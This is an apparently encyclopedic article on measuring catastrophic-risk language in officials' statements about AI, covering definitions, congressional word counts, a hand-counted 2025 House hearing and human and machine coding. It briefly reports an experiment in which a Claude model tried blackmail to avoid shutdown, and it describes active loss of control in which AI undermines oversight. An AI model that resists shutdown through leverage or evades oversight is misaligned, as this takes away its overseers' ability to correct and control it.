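# Quantitative analysis of catastrophic-risk language in officials' statements on AI

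## Catastrophic-risk language and the rival explanations for its use

Quantitative analysis of catastrophic-risk language is the attempt to measure how often, when and in what sense public officials present artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible cause of mass death, human extinction or lasting loss of human control. Researchers work from speeches, committee hearings, summit declarations, executive orders and laws. Some count words, while others sort passages by meaning or test whether the words appear before or after news coverage and new legislation. An official here is someone speaking or writing in a public office, such as a legislator, minister or agency head. Scientists and company executives who testify at hearings are witnesses, and counting them as officials can make a legislature look more alarmed than its members are. Few published studies separate catastrophic-risk terms from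 talk about AI in general, so there is little evidence on the terms themselves.

On 2 December 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, told the US Senate that AI was a national emergency and "could escape human control and threaten the very existence of humanity" (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026). The declaration had no legal force, since only the president can formally declare a national emergency (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026), and no vote followed. Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. But Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027. Measuring catastrophic-risk language could show whether speeches like this one help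 predict what the US government will do about AI.

### What the terms mean

Sanders's sentence joins a mechanism (AI escapes control) to an outcome (the end of humanity). Some of the debate's standard terms refer to mechanisms and others to outcomes, so they are not interchangeable.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. The term covers any cause, including an asteroid impact. *Catastrophic risk* is a broader and vaguer term, which also covers disasters that kill a great many people but leave the survivors able to rebuild.

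*Loss of control* is a mechanism in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot reliably regain control. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate distinguishes a passive from an active form. In the passive form, people stop overseeing a system properly, perhaps because its decisions come too fast to follow or because they trust automation too much. In the active form, the system itself undermines oversight, either because someone designed it to or because its behaviour conflicts with what people intended. Neither form has to end in extinction. Some experts argue that either could if the system gained power over weapons or financial systems, but a speaker who warns of loss of control may not be making that further claim. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, warned in October 2025 of autonomous systems that "may evade human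 oversight and control", but added that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". Classifying his speech as a warning of existential risk would therefore misread it.

*Superintelligence* refers to a level of ability, but definitions of that level differ. The House of Lords Library defines it as a hypothetical AI that could outcompete humans in all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, sets a lower threshold. It includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", a criterion that concerns danger and has little to do with the system's other abilities.

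*Frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, does not necessarily imply danger. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used "frontier" both with and without that implication in a September 2026 speech. She said Europe did not have to develop the frontier technology itself to get the most value from it, which *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reads as a shift in economic strategy. She also wanted Europe to help "pace the frontier", that is, to slow the most advanced development. The Commission's own summary of the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), adds a third use, "frontier labs", which is a name for certain companies. A count of the word "frontier" would not distinguish these uses.

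Searching for more explicit terms does not remove the difficulty. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the academic literature on AI and existential risk by searching two databases for phrases such as "existential risk", "catastrophic risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". The search returned 188 distinct publications, and they kept 81. Many of the others did not meet their criteria, for example because they mentioned existential risk only briefly. The same phrases would also have missed Sanders's sentence about escaping human control, which states an existential risk very plainly but contains none of them.

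### How the terms reached officials

Worries about losing control of machines go back to the early days of computer science. Two public appeals brought them into politics in 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. The letter includes a series of questions about propaganda, the automation of jobs and nonhuman minds that might replace people, ending with "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" It has more than 31,000 signatures.

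Ten weeks later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a single sentence that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that governments needed to confront the risk seriously and set up institutions in advance.

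Von der Leyen read the extinction statement in full to the European Parliament within four months of its release (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She then proposed a global panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one for climate change, and urged the Parliament to finish work on the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed well before the statement appeared. In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit, where governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI.

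### Attention and emphasis

In the study of political communication, *agenda-setting* concerns which subjects get attention, as distinct from how people present them. Subjects compete for attention because legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space. Heavy news coverage of a subject tends to make the public and officials treat it as important, whatever they conclude about it. Officials also influence coverage, since a minister's speech is itself news. Researchers call the amount of coverage a subject receives in a given period its *media salience*.

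*Framing* is the choice of which aspect of a subject to stress. A legislator can present AI as a danger, a source of growth or a contest with China, and each frame makes a different policy look like the obvious response. Sanders used several frames in one speech, covering jobs, privacy, democracy, children's emotional well-being and human survival. A researcher studying agenda-setting would count this as one more speech about AI, but one studying framing would have to decide how much of it concerned catastrophe.

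Bareis and colleagues describe existential risk as a "particularly emotional and drastic frame". They argue that it attracts a great deal of media attention because it implies that time to act is running out and that delay could mean losing everything. This is plausible, but they reviewed academic papers and did not measure news coverage.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

Officials' use of catastrophic-risk language may signal that action is coming. A legislator who comes to fear an AI disaster would presumably talk about it and then try to prevent it, and a government preparing a law would presumably want to prepare the public too. If so, the language should rise before *policy action*, meaning a decision with legal or budgetary effect, anywhere from the introduction of a bill to a rule in force. This pattern should hold after controlling for news coverage. Officials who use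 the language most should later sponsor and vote for more AI bills than otherwise similar colleagues. The policies should also address the risks that officials describe. A law on deepfakes that followed a rise in talk of extinction would be weak support for this explanation.

Sometimes the legislation comes before the language. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders announced a forthcoming bill on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, three months before the emergency speech. The speech partly promoted a bill that already existed. Von der Leyen's use of the extinction statement in 2023 had a similar relation to the AI Act. In such cases language and action go together, but the language can't be used to predict whether a bill will appear, and at most it could help predict whether the bill will pass.

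A less flattering explanation is that officials talk about whatever is in the news. If so, their use of catastrophic-risk language should rise days or weeks after coverage does and fall after coverage declines, and much of the rise should come from officials with no record on the subject. Their words should also add little to a forecast of policy that already accounts for the volume of coverage. The usual tool for testing this explanation is the *Granger test*, which checks whether past values of one series (say, weekly news stories) improve forecasts of another (weekly mentions in speeches) beyond what the second series' own past provides.

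The test establishes order in time, not causation. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, reported the senator's speech on the morning of 2 December, before he gave it. In hourly data the news would come first, even though the planned speech prompted the story. Giella dates the speech to the Tuesday, a day earlier than Curi and Gioino do, so a researcher using her date would find the opposite order. One speech hardly matters in a series of thousands, but advance briefing is routine in politics, so the bias may not average out.

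News and official language may also move together because both respond to the same events, such as a new model, an accident or a warning from prominent experts. If so, both should jump soon after a datable event, with neither consistently ahead, and the link between them should weaken once the researcher accounts for the event. Officials might even repeat the exact words of a warning, as von der Leyen did with "pace the frontier". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, coined the phrase in an essay of 12 September 2026, according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026), and von der Leyen used it four days later. She explained that the heads of the most advanced companies had said it was time to slow down. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) describes US lawmakers reacting to warnings from inside the industry that same month.

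Even here the news is hard to rule out, because officials often learn of an event from the press. The data can sometimes show whether officials respond more strongly to heavily covered events than to equally serious ones that reporters ignored. Public opinion is another common cause, but it changes more slowly. The press release for the extinction statement cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, so part of the public was worried before the statement came out. A gradual rise in public concern would increase catastrophic-risk language in news, speeches and bills together, without a sudden jump, and an analyst relying on a simple correlation would mistake this shared trend for the influence of one on another.

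The remaining possibility is that officials use the language as a substitute for action. Alarming words let an official appear to respond to a problem without confronting an industry or spending money. If this explanation is correct, there should be a lot of such language and little binding policy for years, not just for the months it takes to pass a bill. Non-binding declarations should become more common, and the officials who speak most about catastrophe should do no more than their colleagues through votes and budgets.

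Britain fits this description in part. Its governments have acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI, and Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models. The House of Lords Library found that no such legislation had appeared by January 2026. But the previous government launched an AI Safety Institute in 2023, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which tests models and funds research. Whether British talk replaced action or led to it depends on whether the researcher counts the institute as action.

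Sanders's speech is just as hard to explain. Curi describes it as part of a political playbook centred on human survival, and Gioino as a preview of what Democrats will attempt in 2027. Sanders has used the Senate floor this way before, speaking for more than eight hours against a tax deal in 2010. He became a national figure, but the deal became law a week later. His lack of results so far is weak evidence about his intentions, because a senator in the minority cannot bring a bill to a vote. The new Congress will be a better test of them, but still an imperfect one, because the committee he expects to chair covers health, education and labour, and his bill went to Commerce.

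These explanations can each be true of different people. A few committed legislators may be signalling while many more follow the headlines, and a total for the whole legislature would combine the two groups.

### Adopted wording as evidence of influence

Both sides of the debate over existential risk treat officials' wording as proof that the idea is influential. On the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* lists quotations from politicians in answer to its title question. Some clearly express concern about existential risk, such as one calling superintelligence among the largest existential threats, but others do not. One politician refuses to vote for "the development of skynet", the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, but is objecting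 to taking away the states' right to regulate AI. Another says only that advanced AI could fundamentally reshape American society. A list of favourable quotations also doesn't show how many officials said nothing of the kind.

Bareis and colleagues, who are critical of existential-risk thinking, make much the same inference. They write that the narrative of catastrophic AI is already "materializing in policy decisions", and their first example is von der Leyen's repetition of the extinction statement. This shows that the statement reached her, but not that the AI Act would have been different without it. Another of their examples is SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic harms. The Center for AI Safety helped to draft it and so did influence the text, but the governor vetoed the bill.

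To show that advocates influenced policy, a researcher would need to establish that an official took the wording from them, that it changed what the official wanted, and that this change affected a decision. Comparing texts can settle the first point quite well but hardly helps with the other two. The March 2026 draft of Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reproduces a long passage of the pause letter, including the line about losing control of civilization. The passage appears in the findings, which give the bill's reasons but impose no requirements, alongside business leaders' predictions about automation and lost jobs. The pause letter had asked for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. The draft would instead halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passes laws that require federal safety review of AI products, protect workers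 from displacement and keep data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills.

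## Word counts in hearings and parliamentary records

The simplest way to study officials' use of catastrophic-risk language is to list words and phrases and count how often they occur. Researchers call this the *dictionary method*. It takes little effort, and anyone with the same texts and list can repeat it. Its errors are easy to overlook because even a bad list produces a number.

### From a record to a rate

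The researcher first chooses a *corpus*, the set of texts in which to count words. For the United States, the obvious candidates are the Congressional Record, which covers floor debate in the House and Senate, and the transcripts of committee hearings. The British equivalent of the Record is Hansard, the edited record of Parliament. Members usually prepare floor speeches in advance, while in a hearing each member gets a few minutes of questions and the witnesses do much of the talking.

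Members can also put documents into the Congressional Record without reading them aloud, and the words may not be their own. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Record for the last two Congresses through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. He estimated that AI had generated 25 percent of the documents submitted in the latest three months. A stock phrase about AI risk could therefore come from a chatbot or an advocacy group's draft.

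A study of hearings on AI also needs a rule for selecting them. *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (2024) describes one for hearings on abortion and genetically modified organisms. The researchers took every hearing that used the subject's name at least three times, used software to find related keywords, and kept the hearings in which words from the longer list appeared more than ten times. They then asked GPT-4 to judge, from the first 3,000 words, whether each hearing was mainly about the subject. This left 26 hearings on abortion and 14 on genetically modified organisms. The same steps would work for AI if the starting words were about AI in general. It would be circular to choose hearings because they contain "extinction" and then report how common the word is in them.

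The next step is to split the text by speaker. In those abortion hearings, 193 members of Congress and 109 witnesses spoke, so witnesses were more than a third of all speakers. *CoCoHD* (2024), a dataset of congressional hearings, covers both groups and allows analysis by participant.

The researcher then writes the dictionary of terms, counts how often they appear, and divides by a denominator such as the total number of words. Dividing can reverse the apparent trend. In an invented example, members of a legislature use the listed terms 40 times in 2 million words one year and 90 times in 9 million words the next, after the archive adds a large set of committee debates. The raw count more than doubles, but the rate per million words halves. Other denominators give different results.

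| Invented legislature | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 90 | More than doubles |
| Hits per million words | 20 | 10 | Halves |
| AI speeches with at least one hit | 20 of 100 (20%) | 50 of 250 (20%) | None |
| Members with at least one hit | 10 of 200 (5%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | Triples |

Dividing catastrophe mentions by all words spoken measures how much of the legislature's total talk concerns AI catastrophe. This rate depends on the agenda, so it falls when members spend more time on other subjects, such as farm subsidies. Dividing by the number of AI speeches measures framing, or how often members bring up catastrophe when they talk about AI. The share of members who use the language measures how widely it has spread. This share is probably the most useful measure for predicting a vote, since each member has one vote however often they say "extinction". Depending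 on the measure, a newspaper could use the same data to report accurately that talk of AI catastrophe had halved, held steady or tripled.

Small counts are also noisy. If hits were independent, chance would typically move a count of 40 by about 6 in either direction (the square root of 40), and so the first year's rate by about 3 per million. The real uncertainty is larger because hits come in clusters. A senator who says "extinction" once is likely to say it again a minute later, and one long speech can shift the year's total. Counting speeches or speakers with at least one hit reduces this problem but discards information about how much each person said.

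### Errors in both directions

Some errors arise because a search counts text unrelated to AI. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of companies' annual reports, matches "AI" only in capitals, because a looser search would also find those letters in "Shanghai" and "Chairman". A congressional transcript prints the chairman's title every time he speaks, so a looser search would badly inflate the count. Matching only capitals can still produce false matches, since "LLM" can mean a large language model or a law degree.

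Errors of meaning are harder to fix. Phrases such as "loss of control" and "out of control" can refer to things other than AI. Researchers can count them only when AI is mentioned nearby, but then they have to decide how near. In the Congressional Record (2026) for 25 February, Senator Chris Murphy called the Department of Homeland Security "out of control", and two pages later Bernie Sanders began a speech on artificial intelligence. Anyone counting the days on which both "out of control" and "artificial intelligence" appeared would record 25 February as a day of concern about uncontrolled AI.

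Searching whole articles can also be too broad. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) describes a news story that contained both "threat" and "artificial intelligence", but the threats were government actions against universities, and AI came up only in a quotation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about its beneficial use. A narrower window would have excluded the story. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which studies company filings, keeps each sentence that mentions AI together with one sentence on either side. In a speech, that window could miss most of a warning, because a member might name AI once and then spend two minutes warning about "these systems" or "this technology".

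Even when a passage is about AI, the danger it mentions may be something else. A member may call China an existential threat in a speech on AI chips. Another may mention extinction only to call it science fiction, and a simple count would include that mention along with sincere warnings. "Existential" also has a loose everyday sense. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story on Rep. Min's website, describes a House roundtable that "took a turn toward the existential". The first fears it lists are that federal workers put sensitive data into chatbots, that people use AI to make pornographic images of others, and that an AI system might, on moral grounds, stop American forces from taking lethal action, which is close to the opposite of the fear that a machine will kill too readily.

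A dictionary also goes out of date. "Superintelligence" is the key term of the bill covered in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), but a researcher who built a word list from the 2023 extinction statement would have had no reason to include it. Adding it now is sensible, provided that the researcher recounts every earlier year with the new list, because otherwise the update will look like a rise in alarm.

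Officials often express alarm in ordinary words. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported how Congress reacted when Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity. One House Democrat said, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency". The quotation mentions neither AI nor catastrophe, and it would not be in the official record unless the member repeated it in a debate or hearing.

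Measuring these errors requires reading a sample of passages. Reading flagged passages gives the search's *precision*, the share of flagged passages that express the concept. *Recall* is the share of all relevant passages that the search flagged, and measuring it takes more work because the reader must also check passages the search did not flag.

In the second year of the invented legislature, the search flagged 50 of 250 AI speeches. Say a reader finds that 35 of the 50 are real warnings, for a precision of 70 percent. She then reads 50 of the 200 unflagged speeches and finds 5 more warnings, which suggests about 20 in all 200. The true total is then about 55, and recall is 35 out of 55, or 64 percent. The corrected share of AI speeches that contain a warning is 22 percent, close to the uncorrected 20. The false flags and missed warnings nearly cancelled out by chance, and they may not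 in another year, so checking one year's text isn't enough to validate a trend.

There is no agreed minimum level of precision. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* used software to sort news stories into 18 topics by their vocabulary and then assessed 20 stories from each. It kept a cybersecurity topic although only 11 of the 20 stories concerned AI risk, and dropped a stock-market topic in which 1 did.

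### A hearing counted by hand

On 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP, which deals with competition between the United States and China, held a hearing on why America must lead in AI. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), is short enough to count by hand. Fourteen members spoke, as did three witnesses: Thomas Mahnken, the head of a defence think tank; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

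| Term | Hits from 14 members | Hits from 3 witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| existential risk | 0 | 0 |
| extinction | 0 | 0 |
| existential threat(s) | 1 (Tokuda) | 0 |
| loss of control | 1 (Tokuda) | 1 (Beall) |
| lose control | 1 (Tokuda) | 1 (Beall) |
| catastrophic | 0 | 1 (Beall) |
| superintelligence | 2 (Torres, Tokuda) | 3 (Beall) |
| frontier AI | 1 (Hinson) | 3 (Clark) |
| Total | 6 | 9 |

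Counting the whole transcript as officials' language would give 15 hits, but only 6 came from members, and not all of those are warnings. Ritchie Torres said the race to superintelligence would probably decide which country is the superpower of the century, and he wanted the United States to pursue it with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Ashley Hinson wanted to keep frontier AI capabilities away from adversaries.

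The remaining hits are from Jill Tokuda, and even these need some care. She told Beall that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats. Beall had not said the word "existential" aloud, so she may have been thinking of his written statement or putting his view more strongly than he did. But she then asked a question of her own that is catastrophic-risk language by any reasonable definition: whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI actor that the world would have to contend with.

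Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, does not appear in the table, although he played a clip from *The Matrix* and said that its nightmare scenario should be a wake-up call for Congress. He explained that the clip showed the last of humankind fighting an AI army that had escaped human control. A search for "rogue AI", one of the phrases that Bareis and colleagues used to search the academic literature, would have found two matches in his remarks, both in his description of the film.

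Two other members are harder to classify. Neal Dunn was disturbed by an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model tried to use blackmail to avoid being switched off, and he worried that his own computer could turn on him. Nathaniel Moran expected AI systems to conduct their own research soon, and to solve problems in ways that people sometimes can't control. If these two are excluded as borderline, the search flags three members, of whom only Tokuda gives a clear warning, and misses Krishnamoorthi, who gives the other. Its precision is one in three and its recall one in two. These numbers are too small to generalise from, but they show that a word count can be a poor measure of who gives warnings even when every word is counted correctly.

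Similarly, Clark's three hits concern Anthropic's position in the industry, the demand for computing power and the need for electricity. He used none of the listed terms when he described the blackmail experiment, which he offered as an example of the risks from powerful AI.

A journalist who followed the hearing got a very different impression from the one the table gives. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) judged that members had shown an awareness that would have been "unthinkable just months ago", and cited seven of them as evidence. Of the three members with hits in the table (Tokuda, Torres and Hinson), only Tokuda is among those seven.

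The journalist recognised warnings better than the word count did, but quoted selectively. Transformer quoted Dusty Johnson's remark that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, but ended the quotation before he concluded that the country had to win the race. He later asked Clark how much getting safety right might reduce the chance of winning, and asked Mahnken whether too much attention to safety could slow America down. Johnson was clearly alarmed, but much of his alarm seems to have been about losing to China.

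The printed text adds other errors. Each line of the transcript has a number, which can end up in the middle of a phrase when software extracts the text. Beall's request for a programme to measure "loss of control risk" becomes "loss of 370 control risk". All four uses of "artificial superintelligence" and Tokuda's "existential threats" also run across line breaks, so an exact search of the raw text would find neither phrase. An answer that must be Beall's is labelled "Mr. Johnson", which would attribute a witness's words to a congressman. In two places "threat" appears as "fret".

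The transcript is also incomplete. Tokuda ran out of time and asked the panel for written answers to her questions about loss of control, but the transcript has only a placeholder for them. It omits the witnesses' written statements too. Including this material would add more of the witnesses' vocabulary to the corpus, but the researcher would have to decide whether documents that nobody read aloud belong in a study of speech.

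### What the AI Index counts

The best-known published figures cover far more text but count mentions of AI in general rather than language about catastrophe. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), mentions of AI in legislative proceedings rose 21.3 percent, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, and have grown more than ninefold since 2016. The researchers searched for "artificial intelligence", in the local language, in the proceedings of 73 countries plus Hong Kong and Macao.

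This series counts a session as one "mention" however often the phrase comes up in it, so a full day's debate on human extinction counts the same as a passing remark about hospital software. In a parliament where AI already comes up at every sitting, the count can't rise any further, even if members begin to spend most of their time on it.

The series also doesn't adjust for the total volume of proceedings searched in each country. Spain accounts for 314 of the mentions in 2024, about a sixth of the total, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123. Spanish legislators may be unusually interested in AI, or their parliament may hold and publish more sessions. For China, the search covers only one document a year, the premier's report on the work of the government. Comparisons between countries are therefore weak. The rise over time is more credible, because most of these differences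 stay roughly the same from year to year.

In the 2025 report, countries whose legislatures mention AI more have generally passed more AI-related bills, though Belgium, Portugal and Russia are among the exceptions. Both figures are totals for 2016 to 2024, so the comparison can't show whether the mentions or the laws came first. The counts also don't separate catastrophic risk from other AI topics, since both rest on the phrase "artificial intelligence", which could easily appear in a law on school computing.

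Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) found that mentions of AI in the US Congressional Record more than tripled from the 115th Congress (2017–18) to the 116th (2019–20). This rise came years before the extinction statement, so attention to AI can grow quickly for other reasons. The 2025 edition found 136 mentions in congressional committee reports in 2023–24, up 83.8 percent on the previous Congress. The two counts are not comparable, because committee reports are written documents, often explaining a bill, while the Congressional Record is a record of debate.

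Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts the witnesses at AI-related hearings. There were 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The jump in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and coincided with the pause letter and the extinction statement, so the counts alone can't separate the effects of these events. They also don't show what the witnesses talked about. The report sorts witnesses by subject, and the largest categories are general AI governance (113 witnesses since 2017) and national security (74), but it has no category for catastrophic risk.

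### How the guest list changes the words

The 2026 report is more useful for its data on who testifies. Between the 115th Congress and 2025, industry's share of witnesses rose from 13 to 37 percent. The share of "other" witnesses, who include civil society groups and nonprofits, rose from 26 to 38 percent. The share of academics fell from 26 to 15 percent, and the share of government witnesses fell from 35 to 10 percent.

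A change like this can alter the language of hearings even if nobody changes their mind. The overall rate is an average of each group's rate, weighted by how much that group speaks. Suppose that government witnesses use catastrophic-risk terms 5 times per 100,000 words, academics and industry witnesses 20 times, and the others 50 times. These rates are invented, but the witness shares are real. If every witness speaks the same amount, the overall rate rises by about a third, from 22.6 terms per 100,000 words with the earlier mix to 29.9 with the later one, although each group's rate is unchanged. A researcher can remove this effect by calculating each group's rate separately and applying the same shares to every year.

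Counting only members' words removes most of the problem, but not all of it. At the June 2025 hearing, Beall supplied 6 of the witnesses' 9 hits. If the committee had replaced him with a second defence analyst like Mahnken, who used none of the terms, those 6 hits would probably have disappeared. Tokuda, a member, might well not have mentioned existential threats either, since she was describing Beall's testimony.

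A few witnesses can have a large influence on word counts. The six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 produced 15 hours of testimony from 21 people. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which studies industry influence on these hearings, begins with a table of who testified, which is also meant to establish who was absent. Such a table is a sensible precaution for word counts too, because committees choose whom to invite, and a list full of people who warn of catastrophe may reflect members' interest in the subject.

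### The missing count

No count of catastrophic-risk terms in Congress appears to have been published through 2026. *What Washington Says About AGI* comes closest. It used language models to look up every member's public statements and score each member's concern about existential risk. The scores depend on a model's judgement of what a member meant, and the statements can come from any setting, so the scores don't measure how often members use these terms in hearings or debates.

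The AI Index cannot fill this gap because its figure for the United Kingdom, 710 mentions from 2016 to 2024, also counts mentions of AI in general rather than only those about catastrophic risk. Its international series ends in 2024 and its witness series in 2025, so neither covers the alarm in Congress that Solender reported in September 2026.

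## Human and machine coding of what speakers mean

The word search of the June 2025 House hearing missed Raja Krishnamoorthi's warning, which anyone reading the transcript would have noticed. *Coding* is a systematic version of that reading, in which a person or a language model decides what the speaker meant in each passage and assigns it to a category. Coding can pick up warnings in ordinary words and leave out stock phrases that aren't meant as warnings. But it relies on judgement, so the researcher has to show that someone else would have coded the passages in much the same way.

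### From a definition to a codebook

*Codebook LLMs* (2024) notes that social scientists who code political texts almost always work from a *codebook*. This document defines each category and gives instructions for applying it. For catastrophic-risk language, the instructions could be to mark a speech if the speaker warns of an AI catastrophe, but not if the speaker only reports someone else's view or mentions the idea to dismiss it.

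The codebook entry still leaves many cases undecided. It would exclude Jill Tokuda's remark about existential threats, because she was describing a witness's testimony. Her question about loss of control should probably count, but only if the codebook allows questions to be coded as warnings. Neal Dunn feared one misbehaving computer, which is hardly a catastrophe, but his fear came from an experiment in which an AI system resisted being switched off. Researchers usually find cases like these by coding a trial batch, and then add a rule for each.

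Coders also have to choose how much text gets a single code. Bernie Sanders's emergency speech discussed human survival along with several other subjects. The whole speech counts as a warning of catastrophe if any mention is enough, but it may not count if coders record only the main theme. Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence* uses a compromise, estimating how the national AI strategies of 86 countries divide their emphasis. Its preliminary results suggest that most strategies combine several frames and that building national capacity is the most common emphasis.

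Coders can use different kinds of categories. *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) distinguishes frames from *topics*, which are recurring groups of related words, and from *narratives*, which arrange events or arguments into a coherent story. Two members can speak about military AI, one framing it as a danger and the other as a contest with China, while both tell a story in which a wise government brings the technology under control. Coding their statements by frame would record a disagreement that coding them by narrative would not.

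### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually check a codebook by having two people code the same passages independently and comparing the results. The percentage of passages on which they agree is easy to understand but badly misleading for a rare category. Suppose two coders read 1,000 speeches on AI and each marks 20 as warnings of catastrophe, but only 10 of these are the same speeches. The coders agree on 980 of the 1,000, or 98 percent, but nearly all of those speeches obviously contain no warning. They agree on only a third of the 30 speeches that at least one of them marked.

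*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who each marked 20 speeches at random would agree about 96.1 percent of the time. With observed agreement of 98 percent, kappa is (0.98 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961), or about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers would normally conclude from a kappa of 0.49 that the codebook needs work.

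A high kappa shows that coders apply the rules consistently, but the rules may still be poor. Two coders could agree perfectly and still misread what some speakers meant if the codebook required them to code every reference to *The Terminator* as a warning.

### What four studies coded

*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined automated language processing with close reading to compare speech transcripts from the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly from 2014 to 2024. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four legislatures after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and concerns about ethics and regulation drove most of the rise. Speakers emphasised defence in the United States, innovation and the workforce in Singapore, ethical governance in the EU, and regulation in Switzerland, where members said comparatively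 little about AI.

The abstract does not list catastrophic risk among its frames or give a share for such language. The "ethics and regulation" frame could include warnings about extinction, but also complaints about biased hiring software. The surge is therefore good evidence of rising attention to AI but very weak evidence of rising alarm about catastrophe.

Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied narratives in European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024. CAIS, a German internet research institute unrelated to the Center for AI Safety, published their results in *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The study found that the narratives changed very little through the release of ChatGPT and the adoption of the AI Act. Parliament mostly told stories with heroes and beneficiaries, in which people can govern AI effectively if they coordinate its regulation.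 The institute's summary mentions security, surveillance and global competition as subjects of these stories. It does not report a category for catastrophic risk or the size of any category.

The remaining two studies had no such category. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach coded the six Senate "Oversight of AI" hearings statement by statement, usually in passages of about three lines. She looked for shared assumptions about technology that serve the industry's interests and found three: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

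Catastrophic risk is missing from this list, although it came up in the hearings. According to the transcript of one U.S. Senate hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, told the witnesses that their testimony reinforced fears of "potentially even human extinction". Leach quotes Blumenthal saying that superhuman AI may be only a couple of years away, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, saying that he fears causing significant harm to the world. She uses both remarks as evidence for the theme of inevitability, since neither man wanted to slow development. This is a reasonable reading for a study of industry influence, but a reader who took her three themes as a complete list of what the hearings covered would wrongly conclude that the senators never discussed extinction.

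Her coding is also hard to check, because she appears to have worked alone and reports no agreement statistic. Her figures for the witnesses are not quite consistent. She says that ten of sixteen participants were industry representatives, but also that 21 people testified. Ten of 21 would be just under half, which weakens the claim that industry dominated the hearings.

### Coding a million and a half speeches

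Leach's 15 hours of testimony are about as much as one person can read carefully. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used a language model to cover 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, from January 2023 to April 2026. They study AI and work, so their findings about the parties don't apply to catastrophic risk, but their method could.

A keyword search in many languages found 19,411 speeches that might concern AI or automation. The search was deliberately broad because a later step could remove false matches but could not recover speeches the search had missed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then read each speech in the original language and classified 5,317 as connecting AI to work. For those, it also recorded whether the speaker saw a threat or an opportunity and what response the speaker wanted, with up to two codes for each.

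Chueri and Törnberg withheld the speaker's party and their own hypotheses from the model, because a party label might have led it to assign typical left-wing opinions to a left-wing speaker. This blinding is incomplete, since the party is often obvious from the speech. But the model also had to base each code on an explicit claim and keep an excerpt as evidence, so readers can check why a speech received its code.

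Smaller models would probably have done worse. *Codebook LLMs* tested freely downloadable models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on three real codebooks, covering protests, political violence and party manifestos. The models struggled to follow the codebooks from instructions alone but improved substantially after training on human-coded examples.

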